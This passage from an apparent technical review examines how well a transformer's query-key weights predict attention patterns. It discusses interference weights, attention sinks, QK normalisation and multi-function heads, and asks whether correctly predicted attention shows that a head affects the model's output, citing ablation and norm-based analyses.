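The example about correctness comes closest to a static prediction. When the model judges whether a banana is yellow, some heads attend from the colour to "banana" if the two match, and others do so if they don't match. The same heads distinguish 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23. For the heads that respond to a match, feature pairs tend to have positive scores through M, and M's eigenvalues are mostly positive. For the heads that respond to a mismatch, both tend to be negative.

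This agrees with the algebra of the previous section, where a positive eigenvalue marks a direction that a head matches with itself. The signs can be computed from the weights without any dictionary. But Kamath and colleagues found the heads by tracing particular prompts and examined their eigenvalues afterwards. Many other heads that don't check whether statements are correct may also have mostly positive eigenvalues.

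Like predictions from weights, the QK attributions for one key explain its score but not its share of attention, which also depends on the other keys' scores. With QK attributions, those scores are known, and Kamath and colleagues can inspect them by hand, but they have no automatic way to find the ones that matter.

### How faithful are the learned parts?

All these methods replace the model's vectors or weights with learned approximations, so a prediction can fail because the approximation is poor even if M is exact. The studies measure this in different ways, so their results are hard to compare directly.

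Yan and colleagues report that in GPT-2, the sparse version of the query, key and value weights has a squared error below 4% in every layer, measured on real activations. Small errors add up when the whole model uses approximations. With all 48 attention and MLP matrices replaced, the model's loss was 3.90, and 16 million tokens of further training reduced it to 3.44. The close match in the layer 9 example, a KL divergence of 0.04, is for one head on one prompt.

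Bushnaq and colleagues measure the loss of the whole model before and after decomposition. The original model has a loss of 2.71, and the decomposed model has a loss of 2.72 when every subcomponent is active. When only the subcomponents that the method identifies as necessary for each token are active, the loss is between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cut-off. The original model had reached that level after 8% to 12% of its training. The subcomponents therefore account for much of what the model does, but the small sets used to explain individual tokens leave out a good deal.

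A harder test is to search for the combinations of supposedly unnecessary subcomponents whose removal does the most damage. A 20-step search finds combinations that raise the KL divergence from the original model's predictions to 0.83, and a 160-step search finds ones that raise it to 25. Some of the subcomponents that the method labels unnecessary must therefore matter in combination. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a decomposition can be faithful without being robust to every such search, but they accept that theirs is not robust to the longer ones.

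There is less evidence for sparse autoencoders. Liu and Deng use existing dictionaries and assume these capture the main structure of the residual stream. They test one of their approximations, normalising each feature separately instead of as part of the full vector. In Gemma-2-9B, feature rankings with and without this step have average correlations of 0.90 to 0.99 for queries and 0.88 to 0.98 for keys. But both rankings come from isolated features, so their agreement doesn't show that either matches the normalisation in a real run.

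Kamath and colleagues keep the part of each vector that the features miss as a separate error term, which shows how much they miss on each prompt. They give no typical size for this error, but in one case it was large enough to block an explanation. In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, they found that heads attend to the right option because of a "correct answer" feature at "1945". They could not trace how the model works out that 1945 is correct, because error terms obscured the information from the question.

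## Why do predictions from weights fail?

Some predictions fail because they leave out part of the attention score. For example, a prediction that uses only the position terms of GPT-2's head 1 won't show that the head attends to copies of the current token. Predictions from learned features can fail in the same way if the features leave out part of what a position contains. A prediction can also be wrong even when the calculation from the weights is exact.

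### Strong connections that real text never uses

A table of token-pair scores has an entry for every pair, including pairs that never occur in the same text. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* tests how many such connections matter, using a transformer small enough to check closely. It has one attention layer with four heads, one MLP layer, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a maximum text length of 1,024 tokens. The model has no normalisation or biases, so researchers at Anthropic could replace the MLP layer with 4,096 learned features, multiply the matrices together, and get a single number for each direct connection between two parts of the model. About 105 million of the 331 million connections are QK weights, one for each head and each pair of inputs, where an input is a token or a position.

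The researchers call a connection an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to what the model does. They use two measures to find such connections. Effectiveness is how much a connection changes the model's output, for better or worse:

effectiveness(w) = ½ E[Var_p(a)]

Here the vector a gives the amount that the connection w adds to each possible next token's logit, and p gives the model's probability for each token. Var_p is the variance of the entries of a, weighted by p, and E averages over the training text. The formula uses a variance because raising every logit by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged. The result approximates the KL divergence between the model's outputs with and without the connection.

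Helpfulness is the average rise in the model's loss when the researchers remove the connection:

helpfulness(w) = E[loss without w − loss with w]

The value is positive if the connection improves the model's predictions and negative if it makes them worse. Helpfulness is the more direct measure but requires a lot of computation. Most connections help on some tokens and hurt on others, so it takes a lot of text to find out which effect is larger.

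The weight from "IN" to "utions" is large but useless, which shows how the two measures differ from size. It can only make predictions worse, but it does little damage because other parts of the model make "utions" less likely. Its effectiveness is about a thousand times lower than that of the most effective connections from "IN". When the researchers ranked these connections by effectiveness, "T" came first and "E", which completes "ACETYLCHOLINE", came second.

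Some large weights are helpful. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, for example, the largest weights promote pieces of Chinese characters. Over the whole model, though, helpful and harmful connections occur at every size. Effectiveness is a better guide than size. In a sample of 1,111 connections, the most effective were all helpful, the moderately effective were a mixture of helpful and harmful, and the rest made almost no difference. Removing the 70% of connections with the least effectiveness raised the loss by only 0.01 nats (the unit for losses that use natural logarithms), from 3.38. Removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1 nats. Removing the same number of connections by size raised the loss much more.

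The QK weights show the same patterns, and the paper's figure gallery includes an example. They are generally less effective and less helpful than connections that act on the logits directly. Part of the reason may be that there are so many of them, which leaves each with a smaller share of the work. A QK weight also has to act through the softmax. Suppose a key gets attention A, and removing a connection lowers its score by w. Its new attention is

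A′ = A e^(−w) / (1 − A(1 − e^(−w)))

If w is 3 and the key had half of the attention, its share falls from 0.5 to 0.05. If the key had only 0.001, less than a thousandth of the attention moves. The same connection can therefore have a large effect on attention in one text and almost none in another. Its effect on the output also depends on how much the information at that key differs from what the head reads on average. If all the keys provide the same information, moving attention among them doesn't change the output. A QK weight with low effectiveness may therefore still predict attention correctly.

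This is one very small model, and its loss was still falling when training stopped after about 98 million tokens. More training might have removed some of the harmful connections. Larger models show signs of interference too. The paper notes that in Claude 3.5 Haiku, many pairs of connected features were never active together across millions of tokens.

### Why training leaves these connections in place

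The proposed cause is superposition, in which a model represents more features than its vectors have dimensions. The features' directions then can't all be perpendicular, so a matrix that connects one pair of features will also connect other pairs.

For example, suppose a head should match each of five features with itself, but its queries and keys have only two numbers. It may do best by spacing the five directions evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart. With vectors of length 1, each feature then scores 1 with itself, 0.31 with its two neighbours and −0.81 with the other two. If neighbouring features never occur in the same text, the score of 0.31 does no harm, and removing it would not lower the training loss. But someone reading the table of scores would see a connection between neighbouring features. The heads in Anthropic's one-layer model have the same problem on a larger scale,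 because each has to fit scores for 5,120 inputs into queries and keys of 64 numbers.

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, studied this in small networks without attention. They trained one network twice, from different random starts, to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then recover them. The useful connections were clearly positive both times, while the interference weights from one run were unrelated to those from the other. This would be expected if interference weights are by-products of compression.

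In this simple case, most interference weights were also smaller than the useful ones, so one could filter them out by size. This stopped working when the network had to learn a more complicated set of connections, with 128 features compressed into 16 numbers, because useful and interfering weights overlapped in size. In another experiment, the features came in two groups that never occurred together. Weights between the groups varied more than weights within a group, and some were very large and negative.

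Olah and colleagues describe these results as preliminary. The results show how training can produce large weights that serve no purpose, but the evidence that this affects QK weights comes mainly from the one-layer transformer.

### Competition in the softmax

Even a connection that the model uses can predict attention badly, because a token with a high score gets little attention if another token scores higher. Suppose a head gives a score of 9 to one kind of token, 6 to another and 0 to everything else. In a text of ten tokens without the first kind, a single token of the second kind gets about 98% of the attention. If a token of the first kind is also present, the second gets only about 5%, although 6 is the correct score in both cases.

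A head can use this competition to follow a rule such as "attend to A if it is present, and otherwise to B". Barbero and colleagues' apostrophe head seems to work this way, with the marker at the start of the text as the fallback. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) point out in *HeadVis* that examining one query and one key at a time, as they did, can't reveal such rules. They don't know how common these rules are. The LessWrong post *an ov coherent toy model of attention head superposition* reports them in small trained models, where heads usually attended to the most important token present instead of spreading their attention over several. In models with two heads, the heads learned opposite orders of preference, so that together they covered more of the text.

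The most common competitor is the attention sink. Suppose the weights predict scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for four ordinary keys. Without a sink, the first key would get 0.64 of the attention. If the text also contains a sink with a score of 6, the sink takes 0.93 and the first key gets 0.05. The four keys are still in the right order, but the predicted amounts are about 14 times too high.

Sinks seem to arise because attention weights must sum to one. When no token is relevant to a head, its attention still has to go somewhere, and attending to the sink adds little to the head's output because the sink's value vector is small. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) tests this explanation on single-head models with a task that requires the head to act only at a trigger token. At every other position, the head put nearly all of its attention on the first token.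 The researchers then replaced the softmax with a function that doesn't force the weights to sum to one. The new model did the task about equally well but had no sink.

Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues prove in *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* (2026) that, under mild conditions, a head's output at a position is zero if and only if that position attends entirely to the sink. A sink can therefore switch a head off for some tokens and leave it on for others. To predict how much attention an ordinary key will get, you need to know whether the head is on.

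A table of token pairs often can't show how strong an attention sink will be, because above the first layer the sink's vector is very different from its token embedding. Súkeník and colleagues compared the first position's vector with those of 256 later tokens in GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1-8B and Gemma 7B. In the middle layers, its cosine similarity with each of the others was zero or negative. They prove that under this condition, for any chosen group of tokens, some QK matrix makes the group attend to the first position. A head could therefore form such a sink, but predicting its strength in a given text still requires the actual vectors.

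Some newer models make the sink easier to predict. Wang (2026), in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, describes a method used in OpenAI's gpt-oss, which adds a learned number b to the softmax of each head:

A(i, j) = exp(score(i, j)) / (exp(b) + Σₖ exp(score(i, k)))

The extra term acts as a key that belongs to no token and has a value of zero. Its score is the same for every query, so one can read it from the weights. But its share of attention also depends on the scores of all the real keys. Wang trained models of 10 million to 350 million parameters with this method and found that the term's average share of attention grew with model size.

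### Normalisation changes the comparison between keys

In a model that normalises its residual vectors, the main part of the score is xᵢᵀ M xⱼ / (σᵢσⱼ). Dividing by σᵢ only makes the attention pattern flatter or sharper, but dividing by σⱼ can change the order of the keys. For example, if xᵢᵀ M xⱼ is 12 for one key and 10 for another, their values of σⱼ are 3 and 2, and σᵢ is 1, then the scores are 4 and 5, so the second key scores higher after normalisation.

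In deeper layers, σ depends on everything earlier layers have added to the position, so one can't calculate it from the embeddings the way one can in GPT-2's first layer.

Some models also normalise the queries and keys themselves. This is called QK normalisation, and Tao, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization*, name Qwen3 and OLMo 3 as examples. Its purpose is to stop scores from growing so large that training becomes unstable. *QK-Normed MLA* (2026) gives the usual form, which divides each query and key by its root mean square and then multiplies each entry by a learned gain. Leaving out RoPE and a small constant that prevents division by zero, the score becomes

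score(i, j) = xᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ G W_K xⱼ / (rms(W_Q xᵢ) × rms(W_K xⱼ))

where rms(z) = √((z₁² + … + zₙ²)/n) and G is a diagonal matrix that contains the products of the query and key gains. The top line is still a fixed matrix between two vectors, but the bottom line changes with both vectors.

RMS normalisation of queries and keys can reverse a prediction based on their plain dot products. Suppose a head's query is (1, 0) and it can attend to keys (3, 0) and (4, 8). The dot products are 3 and 4, so the second key scores higher. After normalisation, with all gains equal to 1, the scores are 2 and 0.89, so the first key scores higher. The second key scored higher before only because it is longer, and normalisation removes that difference, so the first key wins because it points in the same direction as the query.

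Tao and colleagues swapped key lengths between tokens in different texts, leaving key directions unchanged, in models with 190 million parameters. This raised the loss by 0.188 in a standard model but by only 0.00012 in a model with QK normalisation. Attention therefore depends on key lengths in a standard model but hardly at all in a normalised one. Applying the plain formula xᵢᵀ M xⱼ to Qwen3 would reintroduce length differences that the model removes.

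QK normalisation also weakens the argument for studying M by itself. With this normalisation, two heads with the same M could attend differently, because the way training splits M between W_Q and W_K affects the lengths of the queries and keys, and thus the scores.

Exact predictions are still possible for the first layer of a model such as Qwen3, because the token embeddings determine the lengths of the queries and keys as well as their dot products. Normalisation is harder to account for when the vectors are sums of learned features. The numerator still splits into one term for each pair of features, but the length of a key depends on all of its features together. The terms for a single key therefore have the right relative sizes, but comparing keys also requires their lengths.

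Tao and colleagues propose an alternative that would make static predictions even harder. It passes each residual vector through learned sine and cosine functions before computing queries and keys. The combined effect of two features is then no longer the sum of their separate effects, so the score can't be split into contributions from pairs of features. In their tests on models with 190 million to 7 billion parameters, this method gave a lower loss than both standard attention and QK normalisation.

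### Heads that do several things

Researchers often give a head a label such as "previous-token head" after studying it on a single task, but the head may do something else on other text. Luger and colleagues built HeadVis, an interactive tool that displays a head's attention over a broad collection of texts, and used it to re-examine heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

One of these heads was already known to help the model track line width by attending from one line break to an earlier one. On broad text, it also attends from the later part of a split word to the earlier part, such as from "ability" to "interpret". It does the same for years, which the model reads as two tokens, attending from "776" to "1" in 1776. The head's queries and keys form a separate cluster for each of these three behaviours. A single number for the whole head, such as dir_frac, would combine all three and might describe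 none of them well.

Researchers can know that a behaviour exists without knowing exactly when it occurs. When Luger and colleagues tried different years in the same prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986, although the attention patterns and feature scores for the years had suggested a rule that covers 1000 to 1999.

Another head had seemed to select answers to multiple-choice questions, but none of the texts that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. It also responded in dialogues and when the model had to classify the sentiment of a text, and each time it copied something that the model had marked as relevant. Luger and colleagues think this is all one more general behaviour, although they aren't certain. Here the weights helped to correct a description that was too narrow. The "correct answer" feature is nearly perpendicular to several other features that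 mark relevant content, but the head's key weights map them all to similar directions.

The hardest case was a head that attends between places and people. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities as belonging to a country, but one of the five is foreign. In 98% of these sentences, the country attended more to the foreign city than to any of its own. This happens because a country's query points away from the keys of its own cities, with an average cosine similarity of −0.47, and is nearly perpendicular to the keys of foreign ones. A country and its own cities have a similarity of 0.17 in the residual stream, so the head's weights turn a positive similarity into a negative one.

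This rule was much harder to recognise in ordinary text. Some of the texts that activated the head weren't about places, and others mentioned places from only one region. In one passage about Zambia, "Ivory" (from "Ivory Coast") gave 0.87 of its attention to the word "a". An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to that position from the name of a Zambian charity, so the head was again attending between a country and something that didn't belong to it. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention to "a" to 0.08. The rule was right, but no table of token pairs would have predicted that "Ivory" attends to "a".

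These case studies don't show how common such heads are, because the researchers chose heads that looked interesting. They also suspect that some behaviours are spread over several heads, in which case no single QK matrix would reveal them, though they have no confirmed example in a real language model.

### Weighting connections by use

There is a partial remedy for interference, which is to weight each connection by how often its two ends are active together. Applied to the feature-pair scores, this gives

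weighted(f, g) = E[(strength of f at i) × (strength of g at j)] × v_fᵀ M v_g

where E averages over pairs of positions in a sample of text. If two features have a static score of 8 but never occur in the same text, their weighted score is 0. If another pair has a static score of only 2 but the average product of its strengths is 0.05, its weighted score is 0.1, so it now ranks higher.

*Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) finds that training pushes a common type of sparse autoencoder to make features perpendicular if they are active together, but not if they are never active together. Unrelated features can therefore have overlapping directions, and raw scores computed from the weights will make some of them look connected. However, the analysis covers features that are active at the same position, whereas attention connects features at different positions.

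In the one-layer transformer, weighting by joint activity gave results similar to ranking by effectiveness, which worked much better than ranking by size. But neither method removes all the interference. For a feature that responds to the ends of French words, ranking by effectiveness moved unrelated connections to Arabic script down the list, but other harmful connections stayed near the top. Filtering also leaves a long list. In a random sample of 7,765 connections, 47.6% were helpful on average, which suggests that tens of millions of connections in this tiny model are useful. Keeping only 1% of the connections, roughly as many as the original model has parameters, sharply reduced performance.

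Weighting a pair of features by how often they occur together also doesn't show which other keys they will compete with. The Anthropic researchers accept that even a perfect filter would leave softmax competition unsolved. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* relies more on data, using the statistics of recorded queries and keys to find the directions that matter. Because these vectors come from actual runs, there is no need to guess what earlier layers have written.

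These methods are no longer purely static. The researchers needed about 537 million tokens of text to estimate effectiveness in a model with only 2.9 million parameters. One can still test a weighted prediction fairly, because joint activity isn't the same as recorded attention, but the test should use text outside the sample. The prediction also applies only to text similar to the sample. A connection that is never active in ordinary writing may become active in an unusual prompt. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that interference weights are one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. Filtering out unused connections makes predictions for ordinary text more accurate, but it could hide the connections that matter for such inputs.

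## Does a correctly predicted pattern show that the head affects the output?

A prediction from weights can match a head's recorded attention perfectly without showing that the model's output depends on that head. Four claims are easy to confuse here:

1. The weights predict the attention pattern.
2. The weights produce the attention pattern.
3. The attention pattern changes what the head writes.
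4. What the head writes changes the model's answer.

Testing whether the weights predict the pattern requires comparing the prediction with recorded attention. Mechanistic Validity's *B03 — OV / QK Decomposition*, a guide to testing claims about parts of models, points out that QK weights reveal which pattern a head favors, but not whether that pattern occurs on relevant text. A prediction can also be correct without using whatever causes the pattern. For example, effective rank helps predict how far back a head attends, although it has no term for distance.

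Given the residual vectors, a head's query and key weights, the position scheme and the softmax determine its attention pattern by construction. This is as true of useless heads as of important ones, so it can't show which heads matter.

The pattern doesn't always change what the head writes. If every position supplies the same vector, any pattern gives the same result, because the attention weights sum to one. Even when the pattern does change what the head writes, the model's answer may stay the same. Later layers may not use what the head writes, another head may write the same thing, or the leading answer may be so far ahead that a small change doesn't affect which answer comes first.

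A head can also affect the output when its pattern makes no difference. If every position supplies the same vector, changing the pattern has no effect, but removing the head might change the answer completely.

### Two heads with the same pattern

Write wⱼ for W_OV xⱼ, the vector that position j supplies through the OV matrix. In this notation, the head writes

output(i) = Σⱼ A(i, j) wⱼ

Two heads in the same layer with the same query and key weights have the same attention pattern on every text. But if one head's OV matrix is the negative of the other's, their outputs cancel out. If one has an OV matrix of zeros, it writes nothing. Measuring M or the attention pattern cannot distinguish these heads.

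The following example has nearly all the attention on a position whose vector is close to zero.

| Position | Attention | Vector supplied | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.95 | (0.02, 0) | (0.019, 0) |
| 2 | 0.04 | (5, 0) | (0.2, 0) |
| 3 | 0.01 | (0, 3) | (0, 0.03) |

The head writes the sum, (0.219, 0.03). Position 2 gets less than a twentieth of the attention but contributes about ten times as much as position 1, which behaves like an attention sink.

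Suppose a static prediction gives 0.95, 0.01 and 0.04. It gets the top key right, and its total variation distance from the real pattern is only 0.03. But a head with the predicted pattern would write (0.069, 0.12), which points in a very different direction from the real output. A small error in the attention pattern can therefore cause a large error in the output if it falls on positions with long vectors.

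### How much a head writes

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues made this argument in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020), when most studies of transformers looked only at attention weights. They proposed measuring the length of A(i, j) wⱼ instead, and called this norm-based analysis. Elhage and colleagues' displays similarly multiply attention by the length of the value vector.

They tested norm-based analysis on BERT-base, which has 144 heads, using 992 Wikipedia passages. BERT's input includes a separator token after each paragraph. Earlier work had found that many heads give this token a lot of attention, but that changing the amount barely affected BERT's predictions. Norm-based analysis explains why. The separator's vectors are short, so it contributes little despite the attention it gets.

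The Spearman correlation between attention weight and vector length was −0.69 for the separator, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for ordinary tokens. These figures pool all heads and layers, so the −0.69 may largely reflect differences between heads, with those that attend most to the separator having the shortest vectors for it.

Common words also had shorter vectors. A word's frequency rank (1 is the most common) had a correlation of 0.75 with the length of its vector, but only 0.06 with its attention weight. BERT therefore reduces the influence of common words mainly through the values, and an analysis of M alone would not show this.

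Even if a head's output vector is long, the head may not affect the answer. Another long vector can cancel it, or it can point in a direction that has nothing to do with the answer.

### What a head writes towards

A language model computes the logit of each possible next token by taking the dot product of the final residual vector (after normalisation) with a fixed vector for that token. Let u be this vector for the correct answer. The direct contribution of position j, through one head, to the answer's logit is

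φ(j) = A(i, j) × uᵀ wⱼ

If u is (0, 1) in the example above, the three contributions are 0, 0 and 0.03, so everything the head adds to the answer comes from the position with 1% of the attention.

*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) uses this quantity to find heads that retrieve information from long texts. Earlier methods look for heads that attend to the relevant passage, and sometimes also require the attended token to be the one the model generates. These methods work when the answer is copied from the passage. The paper uses the NoLiMa benchmark, where the model has to understand a sentence hidden in a long text and the answer may share no words with it. In the paper's example, two heads attend to "Eiffel Tower" when the answer is "Yuki". One gives it 0.30 of its attention but adds almost nothing to the logit for "Yuki",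 while the other gives it 0.08 and adds 1.3.

They prove that two existing methods that add up attention to relevant positions give the same score to two heads with identical patterns but different output weights, because the methods' formulas contain only attention weights. They also prove that attention is enough if a head writes equally strongly towards the answer from every position. In that case, their own score reduces to a comparison of attention inside and outside the relevant passage.

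Their own score adds up φ over the relevant passage and subtracts the average for a stretch of the same length elsewhere in the text. They then average this difference over the steps at which the model produces the answer. To test the score, they replaced the query vector of each high-scoring head with an average one. The head keeps its values and OV matrix, but its attention no longer depends on the content of the current position. The test therefore gives evidence on whether the answer depends on where these heads attend.

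In Qwen3-8B, the average overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones was 0.401 on a scale from 0 to 1. Altering the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 4% of the total, reduced it to 0.000. Altering the 50 heads chosen by the best earlier method reduced it to 0.292, and altering randomly chosen heads never reduced it below 0.358. The damage was specific to finding things in the text, since the model could still do simple arithmetic and name the country a city is in.

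Much of this improvement comes from comparing the passage with the rest of the text, not from the OV matrix. When Gema and colleagues kept that comparison but replaced φ with attention, altering the top 50 heads reduced the overlap to 0.148, about halfway between the results of the earlier method and theirs. Across six models, including φ clearly helped in three and made little difference in two. In the sixth, Gemma-3-27B, attention alone worked better. Altering 20 heads chosen by attention left an overlap of 0.118, compared with 0.369 for heads chosen by φ. Attention is therefore often, but not reliably, a good guide to which heads matter.

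The result may be circular, since altering heads chosen for raising the answer's logit will naturally lower that logit. As a control, Gema and colleagues altered the heads with the most negative scores, which they describe as contributing to the answer mostly from outside the passage, and performance hardly changed. But a head that reads the passage and lowers the answer's logit also gets a negative score, so this control doesn't fully rule out circularity.

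A large φ also doesn't guarantee a large effect. The formula covers only the direct path from the head to the output, and later layers can amplify or cancel what the head wrote. For two models, Gema and colleagues also ran the text without the relevant passage, inserted one head's activation from the normal run, and measured how far the answer recovered. Only two of the top ten heads by φ in Qwen3-8B, and three in Gemma-3-12B, were also among the ten most important by this test. Some of the disagreement may come from heads that do the same job, because changing them one at a time understates their importance.

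### Is attention an explanation?

The 2019 dispute over whether attention explains a model's output concerned a simpler kind of model than a transformer. In this kind of model, a recurrent network produces a vector for each word, a single attention layer averages these vectors, and a classifier uses the average to decide, for example, whether a film review is positive. Each text has only one attention pattern, so the words with the most attention can look like the reason for the decision.

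Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights of trained models and kept everything else fixed. First, they shuffled each text's weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. In many texts the change was small even when one word had most of the attention. They then searched for the pattern that differed most from the original while moving the output by at most 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). For a large share of texts, the search found patterns whose Jensen–Shannon divergence from the original was close to the maximum of 0.69. In one negative review, the model attended mostly to "waste", but an alternative pattern that attended to "was" gave the same output.

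The algebra above suggests how this can happen. A recurrent network's vector for one word contains information from the words around it, so many positions may supply nearly the same information. When Jain and Wallace used a network that processes each word separately, attention agreed much better with the gradients, with Kendall's tau on film reviews rising from 0.37 to about 0.65. Shuffling the attention weights also changed the output more when a few words determined the answer, as in hospital notes that record diabetes.

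Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, asked the narrower question of whether attention weights show which inputs matter to the attention layer itself. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one, and checked whether the classifier's decision changed. Their main models attended over the sentences of a document, usually ten or fewer. On four datasets, they compared removing the most-attended sentence with removing a random one. In 84% to 90% of documents, neither removal changed the decision. When only one removal changed it, that was usually the removal of the most-attended sentence.

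They also removed items in order of importance until the decision changed, since a good ranking should need few removals. Ranking by attention needed fewer than a random order, but often more than ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight. In every model whose vectors drew on surrounding words, the gradient ranking was faster at least 1.6 times as often as it was slower. Ranking by the gradient multiplied by the attention weight was often slightly faster still. This product is closely related to φ. If the output is linear in what the attention layer writes, the gradient with respect to A(i, j) is uᵀwⱼ, and multiplying it by A(i, j) gives φ(j).

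In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied mainly to Jain and Wallace. They objected that a trained model computes its attention weights, and no model has been shown to produce the patterns chosen by hand for each text. They also argued that finding a second explanation doesn't make the first one false, especially when a classifier reduces hundreds of attention weights to one number.

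They first tested whether the models needed attention at all. They trained versions that gave every word equal weight and compared F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. On two news datasets the scores fell by less than 0.01, so they dropped those datasets as uninformative. On film reviews the score fell from 0.902 to 0.879, and on diabetes records from 0.775 to 0.706. They also retrained the ordinary model from eight random starting points to see how much its attention varied between runs. It varied a lot on diabetes records without the diagnosis, which makes Jain and Wallace's alternative patterns there less surprising.

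Next, they trained whole models to give the same outputs as the original while attending differently. This is harder than searching text by text, because one set of weights has to work for every text, but it still succeeded. On film reviews, one such model had an F1 of 0.906, and its outputs differed from the original's by 0.014 on average, although its attention differed by 0.405 in Jensen–Shannon divergence.

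Finally, they gave fixed attention patterns to a simple network that processes each word separately, and trained it to classify the texts. A pattern that picks out informative words should help the network classify them.

| Source of the attention weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
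| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Model trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original model's attention was the most useful on three datasets and practically tied for best on the fourth. This is good evidence that learned attention contains information about which words matter for the task. It is weaker evidence that the original model's output depends on the pattern, because a different network did the classifying. The alternative models in this test were also more extreme than the one just described, with divergences of about 0.58 to 0.65.

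The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish a plausible explanation, which makes sense to people, from a faithful one, which describes what the model did. They defend attention mainly as a plausible explanation, and accept that their results should worry anyone who wants a single faithful one. Of the evidence in this debate, the alternative models they trained bear most directly on static predictions. Two models can have different attention weights, both fully produced by their parameters, and still give nearly the same answers. Someone could therefore predict each model's attention perfectly without learning whether the model's answers depend on that attention.

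Later work suggests that the answer depends on the task and the purpose. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021), a review, cites a finding that attention agrees with other importance measures and with human judgement when a task involves two texts, such as a question and a passage, but is not a faithful explanation when it involves only one. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, studied only tasks where attention correlates well with importance, and concluded from experiments with people that showing them attention was still not an effective way to increase their trust in the model.

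The 2019 experiments don't settle the question for a language model with hundreds of heads. Serrano and Smith say they didn't test multi-head attention, and *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* notes that the debate has mostly concerned classifiers. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) describe how researchers have since moved from viewing attention to altering heads, but warn that these results can also be ambiguous. If two heads do the same job, removing either one alone has little effect, even though removing both may have a large one.

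### Replacing attention with a fixed pattern

A more direct test of whether a head's changing attention matters is to hold its pattern fixed. *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* does this by giving a head its average recorded pattern for every text. In that paper, "static" means the same for every input, not derived from the weights.

The paper stores each average compactly, as one number for each key position and one for each distance:

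P(i, j) = exp(α(j) + ρ(i − j)) / Σₖ exp(α(k) + ρ(i − k)), with k running from 1 to i

Here α(j) is the preference for position j, and ρ(i − j) is the preference for the distance i − j. The head's output is still Σⱼ P(i, j) wⱼ, which depends on the text through the values.

The main experiment used a model with 124 million parameters and 144 heads, halfway through training. For each head, the researchers measured how much its attention varied across texts, as the average squared difference from its mean pattern. They then replaced one head at a time and measured the rise in loss on new text. Among the 118 heads that the compact formula fitted well enough, the Spearman correlation between variation and the rise in loss was 0.72. Heads whose attention varied more tended to spread it less widely and to be in later layers, but a correlation of 0.54 remained after controlling for both.

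The prediction was better when it took account of what the head writes. One score was based on how far the replacement turns the residual vector, which includes the effect of the values and the OV matrix. This score had a correlation of 0.81 with how much the replacement hurt the model's performance, compared with 0.65 for the size of the head's output alone.

A head can be important even if replacing its attention pattern with a fixed one has little effect. For example, if a head attends entirely to the previous token in every text, its pattern never varies, so fixing it changes nothing. But removing the head might disable every induction head that depends on it. The researchers therefore treat variation as a measure of how well a fixed pattern can stand in for a head, not of how important the head is.

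They also compared fixing heads with removing them. After fixing the half of the heads that varied least, they trained the model on the rest of its data. Its perplexity (the exponential of the loss) ended 2.5% higher than that of an ordinary model. Removing the same heads raised it by 3.0%, and fixing randomly chosen heads raised it by 3.6%. The output of the low-variation heads therefore has some value even when their attention is fixed, but the model can largely do without it with further training.

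Because of that adjustment, the results depend on when the heads were fixed. Fixing a quarter of them at the midpoint of training raised the final perplexity by about 0.7%, while fixing them at the end, with no training left, raised it by 8.2%. The larger figure is a better measure of how much the finished model relied on attention that responds to the text, because the smaller one reflects how well a model can learn to manage without it. In Qwen3-4B, a larger model that had no further training, fixing a tenth of the heads lowered accuracy on five tasks by an average of 0.37 percentage points.

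The effects of replacing single heads also don't sum to the effect of replacing them together. Replacing the 36 heads with the least variation one at a time raised perplexity by an average of 0.058% per head, which would total about 2%. Replacing all 36 together raised it by 5.1% before any further training. Replacing a set chosen by the change in the residual vector raised perplexity less at first, by 4.1%, but more after further training, by 0.79% compared with 0.67%.

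## What happens when heads picked out by their weights are altered?

Replacing a head's attention with an average pattern tests whether that attention has to vary with the text. Predictions from weights are often narrower, for example that a head finds the previous token because of one part of its QK matrix. A researcher can test such a claim by changing that part and checking whether the model gets worse at a task that should depend on it.

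### Four ways to alter a head

Zero ablation sets a head's output to zero at every position. This also removes any part of the output that is the same on every text, which later layers may treat as a constant. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over many texts, which removes only the variation. Activation patching replaces the head's output with its output from a second prompt. If the two prompts differ only in which of two names comes first, a large effect shows that the head carries information about the order of the names.

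All three methods change the head's output, so they can't show whether the damage comes from where the head attends or from what it passes on. Editing the QK matrix isolates the effect of where it attends, because the values and the OV matrix stay the same. The window restrictions in the passkey test also acted on attention, but an edit can remove one part of the matrix, such as its antisymmetric part, to test whether the model uses that part.

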